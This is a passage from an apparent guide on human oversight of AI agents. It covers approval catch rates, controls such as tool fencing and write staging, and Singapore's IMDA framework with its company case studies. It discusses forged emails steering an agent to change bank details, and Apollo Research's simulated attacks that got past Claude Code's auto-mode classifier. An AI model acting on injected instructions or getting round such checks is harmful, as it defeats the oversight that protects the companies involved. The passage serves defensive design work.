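| 80% | 10 × (1 − 0.80) = 2 |

The 80% figure is invented. The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's study of paid coding testers and should not be taken as the catch rate of invoice clerks, who check different material and handle their own employer's money.

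Results differ even among people who approve agents' commands. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of a browser game missed about a third of the threats across 40,000 plays. At that rate, reviewers would approve about 3.3 of the 10 harmful actions. The players may have been more alert than people at work, because spotting threats was the point of the game.

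A company can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, but it should do so at the normal workload. A rate measured when clerks had three minutes for each request is weak evidence of how many errors they will catch in 36 seconds.

### Changing the classification

A company that doesn't like what it finds in its inventory can change the system's controls without replacing the system. Safin and Balta describe six tactics for this but don't claim the list is complete. Build A's access to bank details shows how the tactics differ.

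A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, regardless of how confident the agent is. Build A would stop before every change of bank details and wait for a clerk to approve the change. An auditor would know where in the process to look for the approval.

With escalation, the agent itself decides when to stop and ask, for example when two messages contradict each other. This saves time when most cases are easy and the difficult ones are hard to predict. But it protects poorly against fraud, because a good forgery contains nothing that would make the agent stop. Safin and Balta also warn that users lose trust in an agent that asks too often or too vaguely.

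Delegating a person's task to another agent has the opposite effect. If a second agent took over the clerk's check, changes to bank details would again go through without human approval. According to Safin and Balta, it is also harder to establish who is responsible for a second agent's error than for a person's.

The other three tactics change what the system can do. Tool provisioning means adding or removing a tool. If the company removed Build A's tool for editing records, the agent could not change bank details, but clerks would have to enter every new address themselves.

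Tool fencing lets the agent keep a tool but restricts how the agent can use it. The editing tool could accept a new address and reject any request that includes a bank account number. This check is part of the tool, so it works even if a forged email has caused the model to request the change. In Safin and Balta's document-sorting example, the agent could use the existing document system, but fencing blocked any changes outside its task.

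Write staging puts a pending stage between the agent's action and the official record. Build A would save the new account number as a pending change, and payments would keep going to the old account until a clerk confirmed the new one. The clerk should phone the supplier on a number already on file, since a number in the email may belong to a fraudster. If the accounting system has no pending stage, the company can build a separate one, although this causes some delay. The company must also make sure that no other program treats pending changes as final.

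For Build A, fencing and staging would work well together. The agent would keep its access to addresses and could propose new bank details, but only a clerk could apply them. The company would then have to rank the remaining actions again. The worst action Build A could take without approval would be either sending an email that reveals confidential information or making a long series of payments of $5,000 or less.

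IMDA advises companies to enforce such gates outside the model where possible. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against this credential and blocks anything that goes beyond it. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers.

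The director gives standing approval here, but only for one month and up to a stated limit. The limit would not catch every mistake. If the system overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount, the total would still be within it.

### What Singapore's framework asks

IMDA used feedback from more than 60 companies to revise its January framework in May 2026, and updated it again on 5 June.

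The framework asks organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. It suggests four kinds of occasion for them:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
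- actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, the second item would require a clerk to approve every email and payment that Build A makes, including a $12 refund. But IMDA also accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, and it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. A company therefore has to decide which irreversible actions are small enough to allow without approval. The exposure calculation can help because it includes both the size of an action and how often it happens.

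IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, without long logs. A person reviewing a plan may need to edit it, not just accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the person answers.

The framework also asks organisations to audit human oversight regularly. The May version added measures of how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that people are approving actions without checking them. An organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

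These measures are easy to collect, but a low rejection rate may only mean that the agent is rarely wrong. Planting errors can show whether this is why the rate is low.

IMDA's case study of Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, comes close to an inventory in practice. Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before the launch, it scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

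| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

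The sorting directs engineers' attention to the requests where mistakes would be hardest to repair. In Tier 1, however, the agent proposes a solution and the user who made the request confirms it, so the person who approves the access is the one who wants it. Dayos regards these actions as fully reversible, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person may read them before the access is withdrawn. The audit might not find the mistake for two weeks, or at all if it isn't in the sample.

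The tiers also need a precise boundary, because granting an access request can mean changing a permission. Dayos classified types of request, whereas an inventory starts with credentials. If the agent's login could still change security settings, a misclassified request might lead the agent to do something that tier 3 forbids.

### When to repeat the inventory

IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which events call for a new review. Its examples include a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, unusual behaviour by the agent and new regulation. It suggests a lighter review for small changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full one for a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy.

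That is sensible if software outside the model enforces the important limits. If Build A's $5,000 limit exists only in its instructions, someone shortening them could accidentally remove the approval gate. Edits to those instructions therefore need the same review as changes to permissions.

A supplier can also change which actions run without approval, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default settings in August. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publication, reported in *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* that Anthropic announced the change a week before it took effect. A company that relied on the old default had a week to update its inventory or specify its own setting.

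Strengthening an automatic check can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. ITmedia also reports that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI safety, ran simulated attacks against auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but it let through about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. A company that updates an automatic check should therefore rerun its old tests as well as new ones.

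### Agents whose actions nobody can list

An inventory takes skilled staff time, and a large organisation may have hundreds of systems that change every few weeks. A complete inventory may also be impossible for open-ended agents. Build A's actions fit in a short table, but a coding agent with a command line can run an unlimited variety of commands.

The work is easier to manage if the time spent on each system depends on what it can reach. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sorts its agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions and human oversight. Lower-level agents get a quick review, while higher-level ones face further checks and, where appropriate, testing. A company could similarly take a few minutes to confirm that an agent has only read access to internal data, then spend its time on systems that can pay, send, edit or delete,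 including old payment programs.

Incompleteness is a more serious problem, because the same action can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it happens. scalex.dev gives the example of an agent reading a settings file on a programmer's computer, which exposes any secret access keys the programmer keeps there. The agent has no way to check for keys before it opens the file, and a list of permitted commands doesn't show whether the file contains them.

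Build A has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its inventory lists "sends an email" but not the possibility that an email could reveal a competitor's price. Someone has to ask what the worst possible email would contain, given everything the agent can read. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through a system. For Build A, the map would show a path from any stranger's email to the bank details in a supplier's record. It would not necessarily show the leak to Harlow, because that confidential data came from the company's own records.

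An inventory therefore cannot list everything an open-ended agent will do, but it can record the limits that the agent's accounts and connections place on it. If the company cannot list the agent's actions individually, the accurate entry is "anything this account can do". If the agent uses a finance manager's login, the company would probably see that entry and create a more limited account.

When Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it at first let only its own employees use them, and only on systems that were not critical. The agents could not connect to external tool servers. The agency is now extending access to other public officers and gradually adding approved connections, beginning with the design program Figma.
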